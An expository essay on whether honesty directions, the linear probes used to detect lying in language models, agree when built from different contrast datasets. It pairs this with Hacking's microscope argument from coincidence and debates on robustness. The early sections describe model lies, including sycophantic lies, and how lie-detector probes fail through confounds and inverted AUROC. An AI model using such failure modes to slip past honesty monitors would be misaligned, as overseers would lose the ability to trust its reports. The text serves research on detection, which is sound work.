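# Agreement between honesty directions built from different contrast datasets

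## Contrast datasets and the distinctions they encode

An honesty direction is a vector that researchers compute from a language model's internal state and use to score text for honesty. To find one, they write two classes of examples, such as true and false statements, run the model on them, and look for the direction in the model's internal space that separates the classes. They hope to use the direction to detect lies, because a lie and a mistake may look identical in the model's output but differ in its internal state.

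A contrast dataset is a set of examples in two classes, which an author writes so that the classes differ in the property under study. Researchers disagree on which two classes to write for honesty. Some use true and false sentences about geography. Others instruct the model to be honest or dishonest, or place it in a scene where a character has a reason to lie. Each dataset relies on an operationalization, the concrete rule its author uses to turn a concept such as honesty into labels. If directions from very different datasets coincide, and the datasets are independent of one another, the agreement might be evidence about the model and not only about one author's idea of honesty. The philosopher Ian Hacking argues similarly that a structure visible through several independent kinds of microscope is not an artefact of any one of them. How independent the datasets are depends first on what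 goes into them.

### From activations to a direction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one computes an update from this vector and the vectors at earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta whose activations have 8,192 entries. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

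A model's activation at a token depends only on its fixed weights and the text up to that token, so the same text always produces the same activation. Two examples in a contrast dataset can therefore have different activations only if their texts differ.

In the simplest contrast datasets, the true and false sentences differ only in a single word. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fill the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" once with the right country and once with a wrong one, producing sentences like "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The city of Baghdad is in China". They draw the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true sentences. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might be mostly true, and the word alone would predict the label. Then they run the model on each sentence and keep one activation. For LLaMA-2-13B,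 an older Meta model, they visualize the activation in layer 15 at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Ying and colleagues' final set-up uses layer 33 and averages over the tokens of the reply. Each choice of layer and token gives a somewhat different vector from the same dataset.

With one activation per example, the rest is arithmetic. Let $\mu^{+}$ be the average of the activations in the first class (true, or honest) and $\mu^{-}$ the average in the second. The difference-of-means direction is

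$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

and the score of any new text with activation $x$ is the projection

$$s(x) = \theta^{\top} x,$$

which means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products.

In a two-dimensional example, two true sentences have the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so $\theta$ = (2, 1). The true sentences then score 9 and 7, and the false ones score 4 and 2. The point halfway between the two averages scores 5.5. If that score is the cut-off, a new sentence with the activation (2, 2) is classified as true because it scores 6. A direction and a cut-off together form a probe, a simple classifier (here a linear one) that researchers train to predict a label from activations.

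Logistic regression, the other common way to get a direction, adjusts the vector until its scores predict the training labels as well as possible. It therefore tilts the vector away from unrelated features that make the scores vary within each class, while the difference of means ignores variation within classes.

Marks and Tegmark consider this tilt a defect for finding the vector along which the model represents truth, but useful for classifying more examples of the same kind. For classification, they use linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means $\theta$ with the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and scores each activation $x$ with $\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$. They prove that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the corrected direction matches the one logistic regression finds with unlimited data.

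The difference-of-means formula also makes plain why the composition of the classes matters so much. Suppose, as much of this literature does, that an activation is roughly a sum of features, where feature $k$ has its own vector $v_k$ and some strength $f_k$ in a given text. Then

$$\theta = \sum_k \left(\bar f_k^{+} - \bar f_k^{-}\right) v_k,$$

where the bars stand for averages over a class. A feature with the same average strength in both classes drops out. Every feature whose average differs stays in, in proportion to the difference, whether or not the author wanted it there. If the false sentences are on average also stranger sentences, $\theta$ contains some strangeness. Labels can in this way follow a confound, a property that varies together with the label, and nothing in the computation gives warning of it.

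### AUROC and inversion

To test a direction, researchers score examples with known labels and check how well the scores separate the two classes. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example of the first class scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the second. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

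Suppose a probe gives three honest replies the scores 9, 6 and 4, and three lies the scores 5, 3 and 1. Of the nine possible pairs of an honest reply and a lie, the honest reply scores higher in eight, all except the 4 paired with the 5. The AUROC is that fraction, 8/9, or about 0.89.

Now suppose that the same probe, on a different dataset, gives the honest replies 5, 3 and 1 and the lies 9, 6 and 4. Only one pair in nine has the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.11. An AUROC below 0.5 is called an inversion, because the probe ranks the two classes in reverse. At 0.5 the scores contain no usable ranking of honest replies against lies, but at 0.11 they separate the classes as well as at 0.89, with the sign wrong. This suggests that the direction tracks something that correlated positively with honesty in the training data and negatively in the new data. Flipping the sign would correct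 the ranking, but someone applying the probe to unlabelled text would not know to do so.

Transfer is a probe's performance on a dataset it was not trained on. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 1 on new data and still classify every reply as honest with its old cut-off. Ignoring the cut-off is useful when testing whether two directions pick out the same thing, but a working lie detector needs a cut-off that remains accurate on new data.

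### What a label of "dishonest" can stand for

In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to cause a false belief. Often the statement is also an unlikely continuation of the text before it and breaks an instruction, if only a general one to be truthful. An author who labels examples by one of these properties usually captures the others too, even without meaning to.

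Falsity is the simplest of these distinctions, since it depends only on whether a sentence matches the world and involves no speaker. Marks and Tegmark study only this one. They define "truth" as the factual correctness of simple declarative sentences, and explicitly exclude insincere opinions ("I like that plan") and wrong answers that someone has asked for.

Later work on language models draws on the definition of lying in Fallis (2009), *What is Lying?*: "you lie when you assert something that you believe to be false". For Fallis, you assert something when you say it and believe that a conversational norm from the philosopher Paul Grice is in effect: do not say what you believe to be false. A man who seriously tells a stranger at a party that he is the Prince of Denmark is lying, but an actor who says the same words on stage is not, because he does not believe that the norm applies there.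 A speaker can also suspend the norm for a single sentence, for example by winking. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a statement can be a lie even if it is true.

Nor does any wish to be believed, and philosophers disagree about whether lying requires that wish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition requires the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the statement. The philosopher Thomas Carson offers two counterexamples in which the speaker still seems to be lying. In the first, a student who cheated tells the dean that he did not, because the dean punishes only students who confess. He isn't trying to convince the dean, and might even enjoy the thought that the dean knows. In the second, a witness who fears the defendant's associates gives false testimony against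 overwhelming evidence and doesn't intend anyone to believe it.

Some defenders of the older view hold that the student and the witness do intend to deceive. Jennifer Lackey argues that they are deceptive in a wider sense, because they conceal information. Others deny that the witness makes a genuine assertion, because he speaks under threat, but this reply does not cover the student, whom nobody has threatened. Lackey's reply covers both cases, but an intention to conceal is much weaker than an intention to be believed, so a definition that requires only the former drops most of what the older one required.

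Fallis's own 2009 definition also faces a counterexample. When Mark Antony tells the Roman crowd that Brutus is an honourable man, he says something he believes is false while the norm against doing so is in effect. The definition counts this as a lie, even though he violates the norm openly so that the crowd will understand the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fallis therefore revised the definition in 2012, in one version by requiring that the speaker intend to communicate something false.

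This dispute over intent is a practical problem for anyone who builds a dataset, because intent needs an audience and a goal, and a bare list of sentences has neither. Whether a language model has intentions is also an open question. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) mentions a substitute definition, under which an AI system deceives if its behaviour causes false beliefs, or lets them continue, and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. This definition avoids intention but still requires someone to establish the system's goals. Belief is hard enough to identify in a model without adding intent, which is a good reason, though one of convenience, to leave intent out of the definition of a model's lie.

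In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's belief by its behaviour. A model's default belief is what it consistently asserts as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to say otherwise, and a lie is a statement that contradicts that belief. To check consistency, they ask the model each question five times with some randomness in the sampling. They also discard questions that the assistant gets wrong, so in the remaining data an answer is false exactly when it contradicts the default belief. This definition doesn't depend on any view of what happens inside the model when it makes an assertion. It also drops Fallis's condition about the norm of conversation, so a model that speaks in character as a flat-earther on request counts as lying. This is deliberate, because a user who reads the false claim comes away with the same wrong content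 whatever the reason for it.

Ying and colleagues instead take the model's answer to an exam question, asked without further context, as its true belief. They then ask again after a user has claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, they label the reply a sycophantic lie. This label assumes that the model has not changed its mind, but one could object that deferring to an expert is sometimes just a change of mind.

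A definition of lying is supposed to exclude misleading, which means causing a false belief without stating anything one believes false. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, contrasts the two in a lecture to statisticians. She would be lying if she said "I'm an expert on statistics", but she could lead someone to the same false conclusion by saying, truthfully, "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel". *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her book of that title, includes a political example, Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which is not a lie if "is" is read strictly as present tense and the relationship was over.

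Saul's rough definition of a lie for the statisticians requires both actual falsity and an intent to deceive. The definition in her book requires neither. Under that definition, a speaker lies if she says something she believes is false while taking herself to be in a setting where speakers vouch for the truth of what they say. Slips of the tongue, metaphor, hyperbole and irony are excluded. Dataset authors label by different rules, which is unsurprising given that even one philosopher needs two definitions of the word for two audiences.

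The remaining two properties, likelihood and compliance with instructions, have little to do with honesty itself, but they matter because of how language models work and are trained. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so every statement is a more or less likely continuation of the text before it. Likely statements are often true, but Marks and Tegmark report that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so every reply either complies or fails to comply with what the user or developer asked for. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a request to say incorrectly where Paris is, followed by the reply that it is in Egypt, which is false but fully complies with the request.

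### One question, five answers

Anna has given her flatmate Ben a letter to post. She has also told him never to say anything to her that he believes is untrue. In the evening she asks him, "Has my letter gone?"

In the first case, Ben left the letter in the outgoing tray at his office and assumes the courier took it, but the courier never came. When Ben says, "Yes, it went this morning," he is making an honest mistake.

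In the second case, the letter is in Ben's coat and he knows it. He tells a plain lie, saying the same words so that Anna will stop asking.

In the third case the letter is again in his coat, but he says, "I was at the post office this morning." He did go there, to buy stamps, but he hopes she will wrongly conclude that he mailed the letter, so his statement is a misleading truth.

In the fourth case, Ben believes the letter is in his coat but says, "Yes, it went this morning." His sister had found it at breakfast and posted it without his knowledge, so his lie happens to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery, and he turns out to be there.

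In the fifth case, Anna and Ben are rehearsing a play. Her line is the question, and his is "Yes, it went this morning." Both of them know the real letter is in his coat. If his line were a statement about that letter, it would be false and Ben would believe it was false, but nobody is taking it that way.

| Case | The statement is false | Ben believes it false | Ben means to cause a false belief | It is an unlikely reply to the question | It breaks an instruction |
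|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Plain lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Accidentally true lie | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scripted role | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The likelihood column assumes that the model is given only Anna's question. Four of the five answers are the same sentence, so they are equally likely in that situation, whatever Ben knows or wants. The answer about the post office is probably less likely because it does not address the question directly, though this is a guess about ordinary conversation rather than a measurement. The last column depends entirely on which instruction applies. In the rehearsal, the instruction is the script, and Ben follows it. If Anna had instead asked him to answer with a plain yes or no, the misleading truth would have broken the instruction,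 while the plain lie would have followed it, at least in its first word.

No two columns give the same labels. Labeling by falsity puts the honest mistake in the same class as the plain lie, and the accidentally true lie in the other. Labeling by belief does the reverse. Under Fallis's definition, the plain lie and the accidentally true lie are lies and the other three answers are not. Under the rough definition in Saul's lecture, only the plain lie is a lie, since the accidentally true one isn't false. If a model took Ben's part, von Klinski and colleagues' rule would also count the scripted role as a lie. But many contrast datasets contain only plain truths and plain lies, for which falsity, belief and intent all give the same labels.

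If a model sees only the question and the sentence "Yes, it went this morning", four of the cases are the same text, so they produce the same activation and every probe must give them the same score. To separate them, the text has to include the details that distinguish them (the coat, the sister, the script). Otherwise, the model itself has to be the speaker, and the researcher has to find out separately what it believes. The standard designs handle this differently.

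### Three standard designs

Lists of true and false statements have no speaker. The model processes "The city of Baghdad is in China" as text that nobody in particular asserts. These lists involve belief only if we assume that the model has learned the facts, which is why Marks and Tegmark use only statements that their models are very likely to understand. The lists don't capture intent. Von Klinski and colleagues describe a later variant in which a user asks the model to state a fact and the true or false sentence is placed in the assistant's turn, as though the model had said it. This gives the sentence a speaker, although the researcher still wrote it.

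Instruction pairs keep the statement the same and change the instruction before it. In the version by Zou and colleagues, as von Klinski and colleagues describe it, one prompt tells the model to behave honestly, the other tells it to answer untruthfully, and the same scientific fact follows both. Zou and colleagues subtract the activations of each pair and extract a direction from the differences with principal component analysis, which finds the main axis along which a set of vectors varies. Because all the facts are true, the class labelled "dishonest" consists of true statements that follow an instruction to say something untrue, and the training data contains no false statements. A user who asks for an untruthful answer also suspends the norm against saying what one believes false, much as the wink does in Fallis's example, so a model that complied would arguably not be lying in Fallis's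 sense.

Role-play scenarios come closer to the everyday notion. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes are among those that von Klinski and colleagues test, use short scenes in which a character stands to gain, sometimes by being truthful and sometimes by deceiving someone. These scenes have an audience and a motive, so it makes sense to ask about intent, though the intent may be a character's. Von Klinski and colleagues' own dataset uses personas instead of incentives. They ask the model whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once as a staunch conspiracy theorist, and keep both answers. The answers are on-policy, meaning the model under study wrote them. Because the persona prompt alone would reveal the label, they also build a version in which both answers follow the conspiracy theorist's prompt.

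In that second version, the true answer is labeled "honest". Ying and colleagues build a dataset from nearly the same materials. Their prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and true and false statements follow. They reason that the user now expects falsehoods, so a true statement violates that expectation and counts as the lie. The two groups therefore give opposite labels to a true statement made by an untruthful character. Each group has an argument for its rule, and a direction built from either dataset could be called an honesty direction.

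| Design | Example | What differs between the classes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" against "The city of Baghdad is in China" | The fact that the sentence states, and so its truth | Sentence template and topic; neither class has an instruction to lie |
| Instruction pairs | A request for honesty or for untruthfulness, then a scientific fact | The instruction | The statement, word for word, and its truth |
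| Role-play scenarios | A character with a reason to tell the truth or a reason to deceive | The character's incentive or persona, and the reply | The general form of the exchange; in von Klinski and colleagues' persona pairs, also the question |

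## Hacking's argument from coincidence and its conditions

In microscopy, an artefact is a feature of the image that comes from the instrument or the specimen's preparation and is not in the specimen itself. Artefacts were once so common that in 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory. As late as the 1860s, biologists were debating whether the globules they saw in living material were real, and these turned out to be artefacts. In *Microscopes*, chapter 11 of *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking (1983) asks what entitles biologists to trust the instrument now. In *Experimental Questions*, Franklin (1993) dates the question to Hacking's 1981 article "Do We See Through a Microscope?".

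Hacking's main opponent is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. He holds that to accept a scientific theory is to believe only that it is right about what people can observe, and that observing means perceiving without instruments. Jupiter's moons count as observable because someone could travel there and look at them. But nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium and look at it, so van Fraassen concludes that we do not see through a microscope.

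### Dots in blood platelets

Hacking's example comes from his first experience in a laboratory. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets. Biologists call them dense bodies because they are dense to electrons, and so show up without staining or any other preparation. The dots moved and changed as cells developed or became diseased, so biologists guessed that they might be important in the blood. But the dots might have been artifacts of the electron microscope.

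The obvious test was to look for the same dots with a technique that relies on different physics. Researchers mounted slices of platelet on a metal grid with a capital letter in each square and photographed them through the electron microscope. They then prepared the slices with particularly striking arrangements of dots for a fluorescence microscope and photographed them again. A fluorescence microscope records light that a stained specimen re-emits. The letters ensured that the researchers were comparing the same part of the same cell. In square P, for example, the dots were in exactly the same places in both pictures. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but five minutes after examining the finished pictures he knew he was wrong.

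Hacking considers electron transmission and light re-emission essentially unrelated processes. If the dots were artefacts, both processes would have repeatedly produced them in the same places, which he thinks would be "a preposterous coincidence".

The argument depends heavily on the dots appearing in the same places. Suppose a square has 100 possible positions for a dot, and each microscope scatters five spurious dots among them at random. There are about 75 million ways to choose five positions out of 100, so the two pictures would match about once in 75 million slices. If the microscopes showed only whether a slice contained any dots, they would agree every time. Real artefacts don't fall at random, so the figure is only an illustration, but a detailed match is far less likely to occur by accident than a "yes" from both instruments.

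### What follows from the match

Hacking concludes only that the dots are part of the specimen and were not produced by the electron microscope or the fluorescence microscope. This conclusion doesn't require knowing what the dots are. "Dense body" just means something that shows up under an electron microscope without preparation, and Hacking leaves it to biochemistry to find out what the dots consist of and what, if anything, they do.

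He therefore distinguishes his argument from a more ambitious one for scientific realism, which holds that it would be a cosmic accident if a false theory correctly predicted many different phenomena. The dense bodies involve no such theory. Hacking even denies that he is explaining the match, since "some definite kind of thing is responsible for the dots" explains very little. In the debate about realism, the alternative to a real entity is a useful tool of thought, while in the laboratory it is a fault in the picture.

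The argument also requires little theory of how the instruments work. Hacking reports Heinz Post's example of the field emission microscope, which produced pictures of ring-shaped molecules. Physicists first thought the pictures showed something like shadows and later decided they were diffraction patterns, but people continued to accept them as correct. The example shows that confidence in an image can survive a reversal of the theory behind it, but not that the confidence was justified. Justifying it requires comparison with other instruments.

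The platelet comparison could not have excluded artefacts from preparing the sample, because both microscopes imaged the same slices. If cutting or mounting the platelets had produced the dots, they would have appeared in the same places in both pictures. So the match counts against artefacts of the two imaging processes, but testing for artefacts of preparation requires a different experiment.

Hacking accepts that even conclusions about the imaging can be wrong. On a hot day, a driver who sees dark patches on the road from several angles, always in the same place, concludes that they are puddles and not a mirage, and may still be wrong. Besides agreement, Hacking gives other reasons why biologists trust their microscopes. They can inject fluid into a part of a cell and watch it arrive, and the structures they see have distinct chemical properties. In 1947, *Life* magazine printed an electron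 micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. According to the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, the title made no sense at the time, because nobody yet understood enough about genes to know what the picture showed.

### The lettered grid

Hacking also argues from the grid that held the platelets. A manufacturer makes such a grid by drawing a large one in pen and ink, lettering its squares, shrinking the drawing photographically and depositing metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the shapes and letters of the original drawing. Hacking says he knows that the picture is accurate because people made the grid to be that way. Anyone who denied this would have to suppose that the shrinking failed to produce a grid, and that a dozen unrelated kinds of microscope then all failed in ways that made the result look like one. Hacking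 contrasts these grids, which anyone can buy in tubes of 100, with van Fraassen's imaginary trip to Jupiter.

Many of these microscopes use light, but Hacking counts them as different methods because they exploit different properties of light, such as how it changes phase in a specimen or how a specimen rotates its polarization. Two instruments can therefore share a lot and still check each other, provided that what they share could not have produced the pattern.

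### Robustness and triangulation

The philosopher William Wimsatt developed a more general account at about the same time. Castellani (2024), in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, quotes his definition that things are robust if they are accessible "in a variety of independent ways". These things may be entities, properties, processes, results or theorems, and the ways include experiments, measurements and mathematical derivations. Wimsatt wants to separate what scientists can rely on from what is unreliable or fleeting. The more independent checks a result passes, the less likely it is that they are all wrong.

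Wimsatt was generalizing an idea of the biologist Richard Levins, who worked with mathematical models of populations. Every such model simplifies, and so is partly false. Levins argued that if several models with different simplifications lead to a similar result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of the simplifications. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". But the models also share assumptions, and the result might depend on those. Castellani reports that Levins thought agreement strongly supports the result only if one is also confident that the shared assumptions are true.

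Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, defend a narrower practice. Following the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, they define triangulation as the use of several independent methods to detect or measure the same property. Its purpose is to check that a result is not an artefact of one method. They apply it to the step from data to a phenomenon, meaning a stable effect such as the dots in the platelets. The further step from the phenomenon to a theory that explains it involves other kinds of reasoning. Hacking restricts his own argument in the same way.

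On their account, the phenomenon is a common cause of the data from each method, and each method adds errors of its own. The limits of agreement become clearer if we also include an error that both methods have in common. Let $h$ be the quantity that researchers want to measure, $c$ the shared error, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the errors peculiar to each method. The two measurements are then

$$x_1 = h + c + e_1, \qquad x_2 = h + c + e_2.$$

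If these four terms vary independently of one another, the covariance of the measurements, which is a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1, x_2) = \operatorname{Var}(h) + \operatorname{Var}(c).$$

The errors specific to each method have dropped out of the covariance, so agreement is evidence against those errors only. The shared error $c$ remains, and the covariance does not distinguish it from $h$. Even if $h$ were constant, the two measurements could agree closely because of $c$ alone.

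Brownian motion, the irregular jiggling of small particles in water, is a good example. A botanist can observe it with many kinds of pollen. Jonah Schupbach, whom Kuorikoski and Marchionni discuss, points out that observing it with another kind of pollen rules out the shape of one kind of grain as the cause. It does not rule out a vital force in all pollen, or some effect of the water. Ruling out the vital force requires particles that were never alive, and ruling out an effect of the water requires a different liquid. Each change of method tests a particular explanation, so ten more species of pollen would add very little.

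Whether two methods are independent also depends on the claim. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the currents that neurons produce when they communicate. Because these physical processes differ, Kuorikoski and Marchionni consider the two methods fairly independent as evidence that a brain area is active. The methods are much less independent as evidence that the area performs a particular mental function, because both then rely on the same assumptions about which brain areas perform which functions.

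### What a second report is worth

The value of agreement can be put in numbers. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds are 1 and correspond to a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, a report $E$ changes the odds of a claim $H$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}.$$

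The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much likelier the report is if the claim is true.

Suppose a microscopist starts with even odds that some dots are real. An electron microscope shows such dots with probability 0.6 if they are real and 0.2 if they are not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. When it shows them, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the probability rises to 0.75. If a fluorescence microscope with the same ratio and independent errors then shows them too, the odds rise to 3 × 3 = 9 and the probability to 0.9.

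If a laboratory assistant had instead copied the electron microscope's result into a second report, the copy would be certain to appear whether or not the dots were real. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so the odds would stay at 3 and the probability at 0.75. Hudson (2026) gives the same case in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, saying that a procedure in which someone merely recalls what another procedure found adds nothing.

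Partial dependence falls between full copying and independence. If the second report is a copy half the time and an independent observation otherwise, the probability of that report, given the electron microscope's report, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the dots are real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if they are not. The ratio is 4/3, which raises the odds to 4 and the probability to 0.8, so copying half the time removes two thirds of the gain in probability that an independent report would give.

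A second report that agrees with the first can make a claim less probable. Suppose each microscope can independently miss real dots, but spurious dots always come from a flaw in the slice that both microscopes are bound to show. Once the electron microscope has shown dots, the probability that the second microscope also shows them is 0.6 if the dots are real and 1 if they aren't. The odds that the dots are real fall from 3 to 1.8, and the probability from 0.75 to about 0.64, because a shared flaw produces agreement more reliably than real dots do.

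| How the second report arises | Its probability after the first report, if the dots are real | The same, if they are not | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.90 |
| A copy half the time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Always a copy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Independent if the dots are real, a shared flaw if they are not | 0.6 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.64 |

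The last row shows why reports must be independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Schupbach doubts that methods are ever fully independent when the claim is false, since there is usually some other reason why they might agree. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that scientists need to worry only about plausible common causes. For example, every experiment requires oxygen because the experimenters breathe it, but nobody thinks oxygen is therefore a likely source of error in all of them. This seems right, although it means the strength of the argument depends on how good scientists are at thinking of plausible errors.

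### Microscopes that people have made to agree

Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, argues that a microscope can be seen equally well as a window onto invisible things or as an engine that creates new things to observe, namely images. He compares these images to rainbows, which anyone can photograph although there is no coloured arch in the sky. Some such images do depict real things. We can establish that a reflection in a lake is a picture of a tree by looking at the tree and comparing its position with that of the reflection. According to van Fraassen, we cannot make such a comparison for a paramecium under a microscope, so we postulate the relation between image and object without having checked it.

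Van Fraassen replied to Hacking directly in 1985. According to *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen’s Recent Work* (Kusch, 2015), he argued that microscopists may have used one kind of microscope as the standard for adjusting another. If so, their agreement is no coincidence, and the two microscopes do not provide independent evidence.

Selecting images could have the same effect. If microscopists keep the pairs of pictures that match and discard the rest as badly stained, they will collect matches whatever the cell contains. Hacking says microscopists learn to disregard certain effects, such as the illusory fringes around objects in an interference microscope. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, mentions Allan Franklin's remedy of varying the rule for selecting data and checking whether the result holds.

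Both worries depend on what happened in the laboratory. A technician can adjust a fluorescence microscope until it shows a lettered grid as an electron microscope does, but that adjustment does not determine where dots will appear in a platelet that neither instrument has imaged. It might pass on a distortion, such as a stretched image, but it would hardly pass on five particular dots. In Hacking's account, researchers chose the platelet slices for their striking electron micrographs before they had any fluorescence pictures, so they could not have been choosing matches. He also says that the dots coincided in each pair. If the researchers had tuned the fluorescence staining until dots appeared where the electron microscope had shown them, van Fraassen's objection would succeed.

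Van Fraassen also offers a different explanation of the match. Similar mechanisms given the same input produce similar images, and we need not believe that the images resemble anything in the specimen. Hacking would dispute the word "similar", since his argument relies on the mechanisms being different. But if the same input accounts for the matching dots, something in the specimen determines where they appear. That is most of what Hacking wanted to establish, and van Fraassen declines only to believe that the image is a faithful picture of the specimen.

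Van Fraassen objects that the argument from the grid is circular. We know that the microscope's image is accurate only if the photographic shrinking preserved the grid, and part of our evidence that it did is that same image. Hacking does say that microscopes are used to check the manufacturing process. One could reply that we can check the early stages of shrinking with the naked eye, and that nothing suggests the process changes once the grid is too small to see. This is a reasonable extrapolation, though van Fraassen can consistently refuse to make it.

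Kusch thinks van Fraassen's replies succeed, but notes that most readers of the exchange have been unmoved. This may be partly because van Fraassen and Hacking have different aims. Van Fraassen only needs to show that agnosticism about the unobservable is coherent. But agnosticism doesn't help a biologist who is deciding whether to spend a year studying dense bodies and needs to know whether they are a fault in the microscope.

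### Conflicting evidence

Stegenga agrees that different kinds of evidence are worth having, but doubts that the advice to seek them is much practical use. Often scientists have only one technique, because they invented it to study something that older techniques could not reach. When they have several, it is hard to show that the techniques are independent, or even to decide what counts as a separate technique. He cites William Bechtel, who argues that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones, so agreement between them comes partly from the calibration.

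Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that nobody needs a general rule for counting methods. Researchers can investigate particular methods by testing them on something already well understood, or by changing what they measure and checking whether the readings change accordingly. Neuroscientists long distrusted fMRI because they did not fully understand its physical basis. An experiment convinced them by showing that direct electrical stimulation of a macaque's brain reliably produced the corresponding images. Independence also comes in degrees, so two methods that share some errors can still support a claim more strongly than either does alone.

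Stegenga's main objection is that different methods usually give conflicting results. His example is influenza. Clinicians tended to believe it spreads through contact and large droplets, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it without providing close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air. They cited mathematical models, a case in which a passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane, and experiments from the 1960s in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters. Because the methods disagree here, scientists can't use agreement to decide between the two views, and collecting further kinds of evidence may only add to the conflict.

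In the earlier numerical example, conflicting reports are easy to weigh. A microscope that shows dots with probability 0.6 if they are real and 0.2 if they are not will fail to show them with probability 0.4 or 0.8 respectively, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. After two positive reports and one failure, all independent, the odds are 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the probability is about 0.82. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept this sort of weighing in principle, but nobody knows the likelihood ratio of an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. They concede that without some basis for weighing the evidence one should suspend judgement, and add that in such a case agreement would also have been worthless as evidence.

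Hacking mentions that the dense bodies in his own example do not show up under every technique. This is a problem only if a technique that should have revealed them failed to. Some techniques cannot show certain things at all, as an ordinary light microscope cannot show unstained transparent material. Anyone who appeals to agreement therefore has to say which methods could have disagreed and what happened when they were tried.

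### The bacterial mesosome

Methods can also agree on something false. The standard example is the mesosome, a pocket of folded membrane that electron micrographs appeared to show inside bacteria. Biologists now generally consider it an artefact. Stegenga cites a 1993 case study by the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, in which biologists had argued that the structure was real because several different methods of preparing samples for electron microscopy had all shown it.

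The usual explanation of the folds is that the chemicals used to fix the cells produced them. If so, the preparations shared the step that caused the damage, and the differences between them did not matter. The knife in the platelet example could be suspected of the same thing, but here the suspicion was correct. All the pictures also came from electron microscopes, so the mesosome never had the kind of support that fluorescence gave the dense bodies.

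Philosophers have drawn different lessons from the episode. Rasmussen took it as evidence against relying on robustness. Sylvia Culp defended robustness in a 1994 reply, arguing that the broader body of independent evidence favoured the view that mesosomes were artefacts. Robert Hudson argued in 1999 that biologists had decided the matter by asking which procedures were reliable, not by counting how many agreed. Rasmussen answered both in 2001.

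Culp's defence explains well what went wrong, but defenders of robustness have to use it carefully. Whenever agreement turns out to be misleading, they can say afterwards that the methods must have shared an error. If they always say this, the principle "trust independent methods that agree" can never fail, and nobody can use it to decide in advance which methods to trust. For the principle to be useful, they have to judge independence beforehand. Before relying on the mesosome, a biologist should have listed what every preparation did to the cell, and then tried one that left out the suspicious steps.

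### One reliable method

Hudson goes further than Stegenga and denies that reaching the same result by several methods has any special advantage. He argues that it makes little sense to add a less reliable method to a reliable one to prove the same thing, and that agreement between methods doesn't help if none of them is reliable. Jean Perrin obtained similar values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, by thirteen procedures, and many philosophers cite this as the classic case of robustness. Hudson thinks instead that one procedure was primary and the others served to calibrate it.

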